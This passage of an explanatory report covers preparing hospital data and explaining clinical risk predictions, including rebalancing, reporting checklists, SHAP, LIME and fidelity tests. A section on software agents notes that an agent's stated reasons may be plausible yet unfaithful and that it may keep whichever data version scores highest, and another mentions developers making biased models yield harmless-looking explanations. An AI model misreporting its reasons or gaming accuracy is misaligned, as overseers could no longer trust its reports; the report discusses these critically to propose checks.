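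Improved accuracy is thus a poor reason for a filter, because removing the difficult patients will often improve accuracy. Lower accuracy is also a poor reason to reject one. Removing impossible values slightly worsened the prediction of long stays, but Subedar and colleagues still recommend it because a model should not learn from heart rates that no patient can have.

Albu and colleagues add that software must be able to repeat every correction when the model is in use. If a researcher fixes 200 typing errors by hand, the model trains on cleaner data than it will receive on the ward. They prefer a fixed rule that sets impossible values to missing. Such a rule for creatinine would have caught the unit error described earlier. They also warn against deleting entries such as ">7650", which a laboratory reports when a result is above the range it can measure. Software that accepts only numbers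 would flag the entry as an error, but it identifies a patient with a very high result.

### Grouping codes and cutting up numbers

Hospitals use thousands of diagnosis codes, many too rare for a model to learn from. Teams therefore combine them into broader groups, which always loses some detail. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026) reports that reducing more than 1,600 codes to 669 categories made rare and very specific conditions harder to distinguish. Albu and colleagues suggest extracting both the original codes and the groups so that the team can compare results.

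The leakage study by Ramadan and colleagues gives a short, adequate reason for this kind of choice. American hospitals switched to a more detailed set of codes in October 2015, partway through the period covered. The researchers translated the new codes back into the old ones so that each disease had the same code throughout, and explained that their question did not require the extra detail. The same reason would not justify this choice in a study of a rare complication, which would need that detail.

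Turning a measurement into a category raises the same issue. The readmission model receives creatinine only as "raised" or "not raised". If the cut-off is 1.3 mg/dL, a patient with an earlier admission scores 22% at 1.29 and 32% at 1.31, although the results are practically the same. The hospital offers follow-up only at the higher score. The team may have a good reason to accept this, such as wanting a table that clinicians can read at a glance. It should then state where the cut-off came from, how many patients lie close to it, and how well the model performs with the measured value.

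### Rebalancing rare outcomes

When few patients have the outcome, some teams rebalance the data before training. They discard some patients without the outcome, copy patients with it, or use a method called SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending similar real ones. The usual reason is that the model would otherwise ignore the rare group.

Rebalancing distorts the readmission model's predicted risks. Of the 12,000 discharges, 2,040 led to readmission and 9,960 did not. To get equal groups, the team keeps all 2,040 readmitted patients and a random 2,040 of the others. This multiplies the odds of readmission for every kind of patient by 9,960 ÷ 2,040, or about 4.9. The predicted risk for a patient with both risk factors rises from 32% to 70%. For a patient with neither, it rises from 12% to 40%, which is above the 30% threshold, so the hospital would offer follow-up to everybody.

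*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found the same distortion in simulations and in a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer. Discarding common cases, copying rare ones and using SMOTE all made the models strongly overestimate risks, and none made them better at ranking patients. Rebalancing helped the models find more of the rare cases, but lowering the threshold for action had a similar effect.

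*Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* (2026) provides a further example, with real patients. In one group, about 11% had the outcome. A standard statistical model's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points without SMOTE and 17.9 with it. The rebalanced model's Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted risks, was 0.130. This is worse than the score of about 0.10 that would have come from giving every patient the same 11% risk.

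The order of the steps matters too. If a team copies or blends patient records before setting some aside for testing, near-copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test data. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (2024) tested this on random data with nothing to predict. The models scored an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level, when the steps were done in the right order, but seemed to perform much better than chance when SMOTE was applied too early.

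To justify rebalancing adequately, a team would therefore have to show what it gained that a lower threshold could not provide, and how it corrected the predicted risks afterwards. Subedar and colleagues, whose data had a death rate of around 10%, chose to adjust the threshold. They report that SMOTE and copying gave similar results, so readers know they tried the alternatives.

### What the reporting guideline and the bias tool ask

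Two documents are the usual references for this kind of disclosure. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for researchers to report about a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for reviewers to use in judging how well a team developed and tested a model. International experts developed both documents through several rounds of voting.

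| Choice | What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report | What PROBAST+AI asks reviewers to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Eligibility rules and the flow of patients through the study | Do the exclusions leave a representative group? |
| Outcome | Definition, timing and the reason for choosing it | Is it appropriate, and did the team assess it the same way for everyone? |
| Moment of prediction | How and when the team measured each input | Would each input be available when clinicians use the model? |
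| Missing values | How the team handled them, with reasons for omitting any data | Did the team handle these patients appropriately? |
| Outliers and cleaning | Any preprocessing and quality checks, and whether they were similar across social groups | Was the preprocessing of inputs similar for all patients? |
| Grouping | How the team transformed or rescaled the inputs | Did the team handle numbers and categories appropriately? |
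| Rebalancing | Why and how, and any later correction of the risks | Did the team correct the risks afterwards? |

Collins and colleagues also ask how users should handle poor or missing inputs once the model is in use, which would cover the patient without a heart-strain test. Moons and colleagues include a separate question about leakage between training and test data.

The checklist requires teams to justify their decisions about the outcome, omitted data and rebalancing, but only to describe general preprocessing. A team could satisfy the preprocessing item by listing its limits for heart rate without defending them. Neither document requires teams to report how a different choice would have changed the results, which is often the most informative part. Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist is a minimum and does not measure quality.

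Few researchers seem to follow even the minimum. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (2026) reviewed 86 studies and found two that acknowledged the original TRIPOD guideline and one that followed TRIPOD+AI, although 34 had published their code. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of PROBAST, partly because so many studies omitted details, such as safeguards against leakage, that the new version's questions would mostly have measured gaps in reporting. Many of those studies predate the new version. Published code helps because readers can see exactly what a team did, but it rarely includes the reasons.

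### When software agents prepare the data

Some teams now leave much of this work to agents, programs that choose and carry out steps with little supervision. *Agentic AI framework for End-to-End Medical Data Inference* (Shimgekar, Vassef and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of seven agents that takes a hospital's file, removes names, picks a suitable model, prepares the data and returns predictions. One agent recommends the preparation steps and another carries them out. Users cannot choose the steps for files above a certain size, such as 50 MB.

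The recommending agent records basic facts about each column, including its type, lowest and highest values, and number of gaps. It then applies fixed rules. For instance, it treats a column as numerical if the number of different values exceeds 80% of the number of rows. In a file of 12,000 discharges, that means more than 9,600 different values. Creatinine, rounded to one or two decimal places, would have a few hundred at most, so by the rule as published the agent would treat it as a category or as text. An advantage of fixed rules is that anyone who reads them can spot this, though a user who saw only the predictions would have no reason to suspect it.

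Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the rules do not adapt to how well the models perform, that nobody has formally evaluated the system, and that it needs audit trails linking each action to an agent or a supervisor. They describe no record of how many patients a step affected or what the alternatives would have produced. A hospital would need both to justify the data preparation to anyone else.

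In other systems that they mention, language models design the whole preparation process. Such an agent can also write a fluent and medically sensible reason for each step. Shimgekar and colleagues cite work in which agents justify their actions by "reflecting on their internal state". That description assumes that the agents can report their internal state accurately, which would have to be shown. The stated reason is another output of the model and, like the generated explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model chose the step.

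One way to test an agent's stated reason for an action is to change the stated cause and see whether the action changes. Suppose an agent deletes the records of the 3,600 untested patients and writes that it did so because 30% of the results were missing. The team can give it the same file with 2% of the results missing, and again with 60%. If it deletes the incomplete records every time, the percentage was not the cause. If its decision changes with the percentage, the stated reason gains support, though the team would have to repeat the test because an agent may act differently from one run to the next.

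For many purposes the hospital does not need to know why the agent deleted 3,600 patients from the data. Whether the deletion was justified depends on the counts, the readmission rates and the comparison with other options, which anybody can check. The same applies to human analysts, who also sometimes think of their reasons afterwards. The agent's actual reason matters more when the hospital lets it work unsupervised on new data, because a false reason does not help predict what the agent will do next.

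Agents could make it much easier to compare different ways of preparing the data, which is one part of giving a good reason. Seven choices with two options each give 128 versions of the dataset, far more than a team would prepare by hand but not many for software. However, the agent may then keep the version that gives the highest accuracy. This would tend to favour discharge codes and filters that remove difficult patients, because both can raise accuracy. The log should therefore contain the results of every version the agent tried, and a named person who knows when each input becomes available should make the final choice.

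## Producing reasons for one patient's prediction

A clinician will eventually ask why this patient scored 32%, and how the team can answer depends on the type of model it chose before training. The team can either build an interpretable model, which lets people read the reasons for a prediction directly, or build a more complex model and apply a post hoc method to explain each prediction.

### Models that people can read

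For records with more than a few facts, a common readable design is the generalised additive model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give its form as:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve that turns that fact into a score. The model adds the scores to a baseline, β₀. E[y] is the predicted risk, and g converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for risks, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that bend let the model represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs.

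Some versions add terms for pairs of facts. The invented readmission model needs one, as its scores show.

| Term | Score for this patient | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (neither fact) | −1.99 | 12% |
| Earlier admission | +0.73 | 22% |
| Raised creatinine | +0.33 | 28% |
| Both together | +0.18 | 32% |

Without the pair term, the patient's predicted risk would be 28% and they would get no extra follow-up. A term's score raises the predicted risk if it is above zero and lowers it if it is below. Each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a risk of 12% to 27%, or one of 50% to 73%. Caruana and colleagues centre each term on zero, so their baseline is the average patient instead of one with neither risk factor.

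They also built a readmission model from real data on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 facts about each. To explain one prediction, they sorted the model's terms by how much each added to that patient's risk score. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the top four terms all counted hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The next two terms were for large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

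These reasons are exact, but they are only six of 4,456 terms. Together they add 1.49 to the log-odds, less than a third of the patient's 4.95 rise above the baseline. Even a fully readable model has to be summarized, and the summary can leave out most of the explanation.

The curves can also be hard to follow. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that many are so jagged that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. Koike proposes restricting each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two facts. With 15 such terms, the model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models on most of six test datasets.

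### A dangerous pattern about asthma

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

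The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew several ways to correct for it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate.

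About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built an additive model from the project's data on 14,199 patients, training it on 9,847 and testing it on the rest. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph that anyone could read. Other graphs indicated that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, probably because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

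The graph for heart rate revealed a problem with the data preparation. It was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Someone had apparently treated all heart rates in the range as normal and entered them as zero.

Because the terms are separate, experts can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, since the model could learn part of the same pattern from related variables such as chronic lung disease. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, 2022) considers the original version correct for an insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under usual care, but not for treatment decisions.

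The case is good evidence that readable models can expose dangerous patterns, although this one was easy to spot because any doctor would find it absurd. The model's predicted risk also jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in how doctors treat the very old or an artefact of the model.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

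Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the clinician does not know which patients. An explanation can even reproduce the model's outputs while using facts that the model does not. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists imitated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

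Her other arguments are more practical. A clinician often knows something that is not in the record, but can't easily adjust a score for it without knowing what the score already includes. Long lists of inputs also lead to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts, and if staff mistype 1% of them, nearly three in four people will have at least one error.

The usual reply is that readable models can be less accurate, and being readable doesn't help a patient whom the model misses. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She presents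 this as a theory that explains her experience, not as a proof.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent studies of tabular records (data in rows and columns) mostly find small differences between models. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026) used 387,407 emergency visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Koike compared models on a public diabetes dataset of 70,692 records. Two smaller studies, *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness* (2026) and *Explainable machine learning identifies knee morphology thresholds* (2026), compared logistic regression with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

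| Task | AUROC of readable model | AUROC of black box |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.858 (additive) | 0.849 (boosted trees), about 0.86 (1990s neural network) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 (additive) | 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.817 (additive) | 0.821 (boosted trees) |
| Diabetes | 0.831 (additive) | 0.824 (better of two) |
| Stiffness of the aorta | 0.931 (logistic regression) | 0.938 (boosted trees) |
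| Tear in the knee cartilage | 0.706 (logistic regression) | 0.732 (boosted trees) |

In the emergency study, the difference of 0.004 means the black box correctly ranked about four more of every 1,000 pairs of one admitted and one discharged patient. Logistic regression scored only 0.742 on the same task, so the choice of readable model affected the score far more than readability itself did. Koike ran the competing models mostly with default settings, so careful tuning might have helped the black boxes.

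*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many facts. In one of Koike's non-medical tests, predicting bicycle hire, the typical error was about 100 bicycles for additive models without pair terms, 49 for the best additive model with them and 41 for the better black box.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of black box, may change the comparison. They are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) notes early clinical studies in which one such model, TabPFN, ranked patients as well as or better than logistic regression and boosted trees. Ebrahim compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression on simulated patients whose true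 risks were known. In most of the 48 main scenarios, the models' risk estimates were about equally accurate. Across 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, however, the foundation models' estimates were clearly closer to the true risks in 25% to 38% of scenarios and clearly further away in none.

The case for readable models is weaker for images. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so a list of scores for each pixel would not help. Rudin also accepts that neural networks brought major gains in accuracy. She describes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and adds up the similarities to name the bird. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. Because the network calculates its prediction from these comparisons, they are better evidence of how it reached that prediction than an explanation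 produced afterwards, but people still cannot read how it measures similarity. The example also uses birds, so it does not show how well the method would work on X-rays.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable models are. This seems reasonable for any tabular clinical model. The developer may need extra time and expertise to build a good interpretable model, but without one the hospital cannot know what it gains from the black box. With the comparison, it can decide whether four more correct rankings in 1,000 are worth losing direct access to the reasons.

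### Five ways to explain a prediction afterwards

If the hospital chooses a black box, its developers can use several post hoc methods, each suited to a different question. The readmission model is small enough to show how these methods work, though it does not need them. The last row assumes that 1,500 of the 12,000 past patients had both risk factors.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the patient at 32% |
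|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much of the difference from a reference does each fact receive? | Earlier admission 13 points, creatinine 7 |
| Local surrogate (LIME) | Which simple formula best imitates the model near this patient? | About 14 points for the admission and 8 for creatinine |
| Counterfactual | What change in the record would change the result? | Without the earlier admission, 16% and no offer |
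| Heat map | Which parts of the image affected the result most? | None, as the model uses no image |
| Similar past cases | What happened to patients like this one? | 480 of 1,500 returned |

### Shapley values

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the facts, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference. The credit for fact i is:

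φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of facts, S is any set of facts that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the size of that set. f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the facts in S, so the last bracket is what fact i adds to them. The first bracket is a weight, and Σ adds up the weighted contributions for every possible S. This is equivalent to adding the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what fact i contributes.

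Two facts can be ordered in two ways, and each order has a weight of one half. The reference is the patient with neither risk factor, whose prediction is 12%.

| Order | Earlier admission adds | Raised creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Admission first | 10 points (12% to 22%) | 10 points (22% to 32%) |
| Creatinine first | 16 points (16% to 32%) | 4 points (12% to 16%) |
| Average | 13 points | 7 points |

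The two credits sum to 20 points, which is the whole rise from 12% to 32%. Each credit is what the fact adds alone (10 or 4 points) plus half of the extra 6 points that the two facts add only when combined.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing the credit meets three conditions: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing fact receives nothing, and a fact's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the fact matters more. These conditions justify the even split, but it hides the effect of having both facts together. A clinician who sees only "13 and 7" cannot tell that either fact alone would have left the patient well below the 30% threshold. Reporting "10, 4 and 6 for having both" would show this.

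The credits also depend on the reference. SHAP usually compares the patient with an average of other patients. Suppose that, of the 12,000 past patients, 6,000 had neither risk factor, 2,000 had only an earlier admission, 2,500 had only raised creatinine and 1,500 had both. Their average predicted risk is 17%. Relative to that average, the earlier admission receives about 10 points and creatinine about 5. The model and the patient are the same, but the credits now explain why this patient's predicted risk is above average. An explanation that gives credits without naming the reference is incomplete.

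For larger models, the software calculates only a sample of the possible sets of facts, because forty facts form more than a trillion sets. Most models cannot run with facts missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients, often ignoring how the facts are related. In the real readmission model, this could create a patient with 19 hospital stays in the past year but none in their lifetime. The credits would then partly reflect how the model treats impossible patients.

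### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model around one patient.

1. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real patient.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the facts, to the model's answers.
5. It reports the weights in that formula as the explanation.

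The readmission model has only four possible records. If each change to the record halves a copy's weight, the best formula gives 14 points to the admission and 8 to creatinine. It predicts 31.3% for the patient rather than 32%, because a plain sum cannot represent the extra 6 points. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the formula gives about 15.5 and 9.5 points. The developer chooses how much each change reduces the weight, and nothing about the patient determines the right value.

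For measured values, LIME gives a slope, the change in the prediction for each unit of the measurement, while SHAP gives a contribution to the prediction, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) explain in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Suppose LIME reports 5 points for each mg/dL of creatinine, and the patient's level is 1.8 when the average is 1.2. The contribution is the slope times the difference from the average, 5 × 0.6, or 3 points. A screen that showed "creatinine: 5" without labelling the number as a slope would mislead many readers.

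### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a change to the record, usually as small as possible, that would lead to a different result. The software searches for one by changing entries in the record and rerunning the model. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this type of explanation in the credit score case.

The patient at 32% has two counterfactuals. Without the earlier admission the score would be 16%, and with normal creatinine it would be 22%, so either change would remove the offer of follow-up. Both statements are exactly true of the model. Deciding which change is "smaller" requires comparing a hospital stay with a blood test, and Rudin points out that the answer can differ from person to person. For a patient just above the creatinine cut-off, a tiny fall in creatinine is enough to remove the offer, so the clinician can see that it depends on a trivial difference. A black box with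 dozens of inputs may have hundreds of counterfactuals, and the software has to select which to show.

### Heat maps and similar cases

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. LIME can produce one by dividing the image into patches, replacing some of them with the average of their neighbours and recording how the prediction changes. Other methods trace the prediction back through the neural network's layers.

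Heat maps can reveal that a model is using the wrong part of an image. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. A heat map highlighting the word would have exposed this. But a map shows only which part of the image the network used, not what it detected there. In another of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical. A bright patch over a lung could likewise accompany a correct diagnosis or a wrong one. Developers should therefore show the maps for the rejected diagnoses too.

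Showing similar past cases is closer to how doctors talk to each other. This works perfectly for the readmission model because the 1,500 patients with both risk factors have identical inputs, and the 480 who returned are exactly 32% of them. With 40 facts, few past patients would match exactly, so the software needs a measure of similarity. If that measure differs from the model's, the cases may be interesting without explaining the prediction. Rudin's bird network avoids this problem because it bases its decision on the comparisons. The number of cases also matters, since a doctor can learn little about a 32% risk from one vivid story of a patient who returned.

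### Why a reason for the score is not a cause

All of these methods explain the prediction, but none shows what would happen if a doctor changed something about the patient. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. A Shapley value would have correctly shown that effect on the prediction, but asthma does not itself make a patient safer.

Less absurd cases are easier to misread. In Şakiroğlu and Çolak's emergency model, the predicted risk of admission changes noticeably at five home medicines. People who take many medicines tend to have more illnesses, so stopping one would not make a patient healthier and might do harm. Şakiroğlu and Çolak warn that being able to inspect a model is different from knowing causes. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their curves, which would change if they added or removed a related fact and retrained the model.

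The 7 points for creatinine therefore do not mean that treatment to lower it would reduce the patient's risk by 7 points. Similarly, the counterfactual shows that the model would predict 22% with normal creatinine, but the medical claim that lowering the patient's creatinine will reduce their risk to 22% needs evidence from a trial or another study designed to find causes.

### What ten clinicians preferred

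*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (March 2026) shows how easily an explanation can slip from the first kind of sentence to the second. Hossain, Khan and colleagues built models of heart disease risk and asked ten cardiologists and internal medicine doctors to rate explanations of them. Each doctor spent 30 minutes on three anonymised cases and scored each type of explanation from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

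| Explanation | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP plot of the whole model | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual statements | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The doctors also saw SHAP plots for individual patients, but Hossain and colleagues report no rating for these. The highest score went to a picture that shows which facts matter across all patients but does not explain any one patient's result.

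One of the counterfactual statements was "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." A similar sentence elsewhere in the paper says that the change would reduce "predicted risk", which is a claim about the model. Leaving out "predicted" turns it into a claim about the patient's actual risk. Other research gives good reason to think that lowering cholesterol protects the heart, but Hossain and colleagues present no causal evidence for the 15%. The figure is also ambiguous, because a 15% decrease from a risk of 20% could mean a fall to 17% or to 5%. The doctors liked these statements because they could act on them. One said, "I can tell the patient what to change", but the study offers no support for using the statements this way.

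The ratings do show what these ten doctors found clear and useful. They found LIME too technical without more training, which matters to a hospital considering whether to display its output. The difference between 4.5 and 4.2 is too small to mean much, since it would vanish if three of the ten had each rated the SHAP plot one point lower. LIME's low score may partly reflect how its output was presented, because Hossain and colleagues give a sentence about cholesterol as an example of LIME's output too.

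Like other readers' ratings, these measure how plausible and useful the explanations seem. They are not evidence of fidelity or of better decisions.

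## Checking that the reasons match the model

A developer can test whether a stated reason is true of the model by changing the patient's record or the model itself and recording what happens to the score and the explanation. Doctors' ratings cannot show this. It makes sense to start by replacing a single input, which takes only a few extra runs, and to leave the planted shortcut until last because it requires training a new model.

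| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a named input | A stated reason that hardly affects the score | A fact that matters but has a near-duplicate in the record |
| Scramble the model | An explanation that does not depend on the model | An explanation that depends on the model but describes it wrongly |
| Repeat for near-identical patients | Reasons that change when the score does not | Reasons that never change and are always wrong |
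| Compare two methods | A misleading list from one of them | A mistake that both methods share |
| Plant a shortcut | A method that cannot find a known reason for the score | A method that finds obvious shortcuts but not subtle ones |

### Replacing a named input

Changing the earlier admission to "no" lowers the readmission patient's score from 32% to 16%. Changing only the creatinine to "not raised" lowers it to 22%. Neither drop matches the Shapley values.

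| Fact | Fall when removed | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier admission | 16 points | 13 points |
| Raised creatinine | 10 points | 7 points |
| Total | 26 points | 20 points |

Both columns are correct. The removal column gives the model's prediction for a patient who differs in that one fact. Six of this patient's points come from having both facts together. Removing either fact removes all six, so the removal column counts them twice. The Shapley column splits them, assigning three to each fact.

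A reader told "earlier admission: 13 points" would expect a score of 19% without the admission, but the model would give 16%. The mistake is harmless at this hospital because both figures are below the 30% threshold. If the threshold were 18%, the reader would expect the patient still to be offered follow-up, but the model's score would be too low.

A developer therefore only needs to check that facts with large credits move the score more than facts with small ones, as they do here, even if the fall does not equal the credit. The sentence giving poor kidney function as the main reason for the 32% fails this check.

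Some developers report instead that the credits add up to the prediction. This proves very little, because changing the credits to 7 and 13 would give the same total. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four public healthcare datasets. SHAP got a perfect score on all of them, but they point out that the method guarantees this result. The equivalent check for LIME is more informative. On data about diabetic eye disease, LIME's simple formula gave the same yes-or-no answer as the model for only 54% of patients, slightly better than random guessing.

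Removing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter. Suppose a model adds 10 points if either the admissions register or an old discharge letter mentions an earlier stay. If both do, deleting one entry doesn't change the score, because the other still adds the 10 points. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) may have met this problem in a diabetes model with 12 inputs, described in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first, but permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the patients and measures the loss of accuracy, ranked it last. They suggest that related facts such as high cholesterol can stand in for blood pressure when it is shuffled, while SHAP also credits blood pressure for its combinations with those facts. That is plausible, but the rank correlations they report between methods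 are not statistically significant, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for them.

One remedy is to remove several inputs at once. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, did this with the MIMIC hospital records. They trained three neural networks to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. For about 1,000 samples per task, they removed the inputs that an explanation ranked as important, and then those it ranked as unimportant. If the explanation matches the model, the first removal should change the prediction a lot and the second very little. As a control, they included a fake explanation that picked inputs at random.

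SHAP and Integrated Gradients did better than the random explanation in all nine combinations of network and task. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input as that input moves from a reference value to its real one. LIME and DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, each did worse than the random explanation in three of the nine. LIME used only 200 altered copies of each record, so a larger sample might have improved its results, but it would also take longer. Fan and colleagues already estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the death task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

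### When the altered patient could not exist

A common objection to removal is that, like SHAP's way of filling gaps, it can create records unlike any real patient's. The score for such a record may show only how the model handles unrealistic data. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports that altering the words in clinical notes can likewise leave incoherent text for which the model still gives a confident prediction.

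A dishonest developer could make a biased model produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, because both methods query the model with artificial records. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites work by Slack and colleagues showing this.

Researchers have proposed drawing the replacement values from similar patients. In the readmission data, 33% of all past patients had raised creatinine, compared with 43% of those with an earlier admission. If the developer hides this patient's creatinine and averages the model's predictions over the values from all past patients, the score falls by 6.7 points. If the values come only from patients with an earlier admission, it falls by 5.7 points. The second method avoids unlikely combinations, but Shapley values calculated this way can give credit to a fact the model never uses because that fact tends to accompany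 one the model does use. Patel describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. To test fidelity, the developer needs a method that is true to the model.

Another remedy is to delete the inputs from the training data as well, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy drops, so that the new model is never tested on records unlike its training data. However, it is a different model and may rely on inputs that the original ignored, such as near-duplicates of the deleted ones. Retraining also requires access to the training process, which hospitals that buy their software rarely have. It is more practical to replace inputs only with values that occur in real records alongside the patient's other facts, and to report how many patients had no such value.

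### Scrambling the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on heat maps for ordinary photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn. After each change they compared the new heat map with the original.

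Grad-CAM maps, which use the network's last image-processing layer, changed as they should when the network's weights were randomized. So did simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights were randomized, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted it, even though its positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map.

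*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays with eight methods. A method passed if scrambling the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's image would. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lung and two on images of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that had failed in 2018, while simple gradients failed on collapsed lung.

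*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the task, which could explain such reversals. A pass in another study is therefore weak evidence, and developers should run the test on their own model and data. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the 2018 procedure to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed greatly after scrambling.

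The shuffled-label version also works for models that use tables of records. If the readmission team shuffled the outcomes among the 12,000 patients and retrained the model, every patient's predicted risk would be close to the average of 17%, and the credits would shrink almost to zero. If the screen still listed poor kidney function as a reason, that reason would not be coming from the model. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that reported every effect backwards would also change when the model did.

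### Repeating the explanation for near-identical patients

Both LIME and the usual form of SHAP rely on random samples, so a developer should first explain the same patient's prediction several times to measure how much the explanations vary. Any later difference between explanations is meaningful only if it is larger than this variation.

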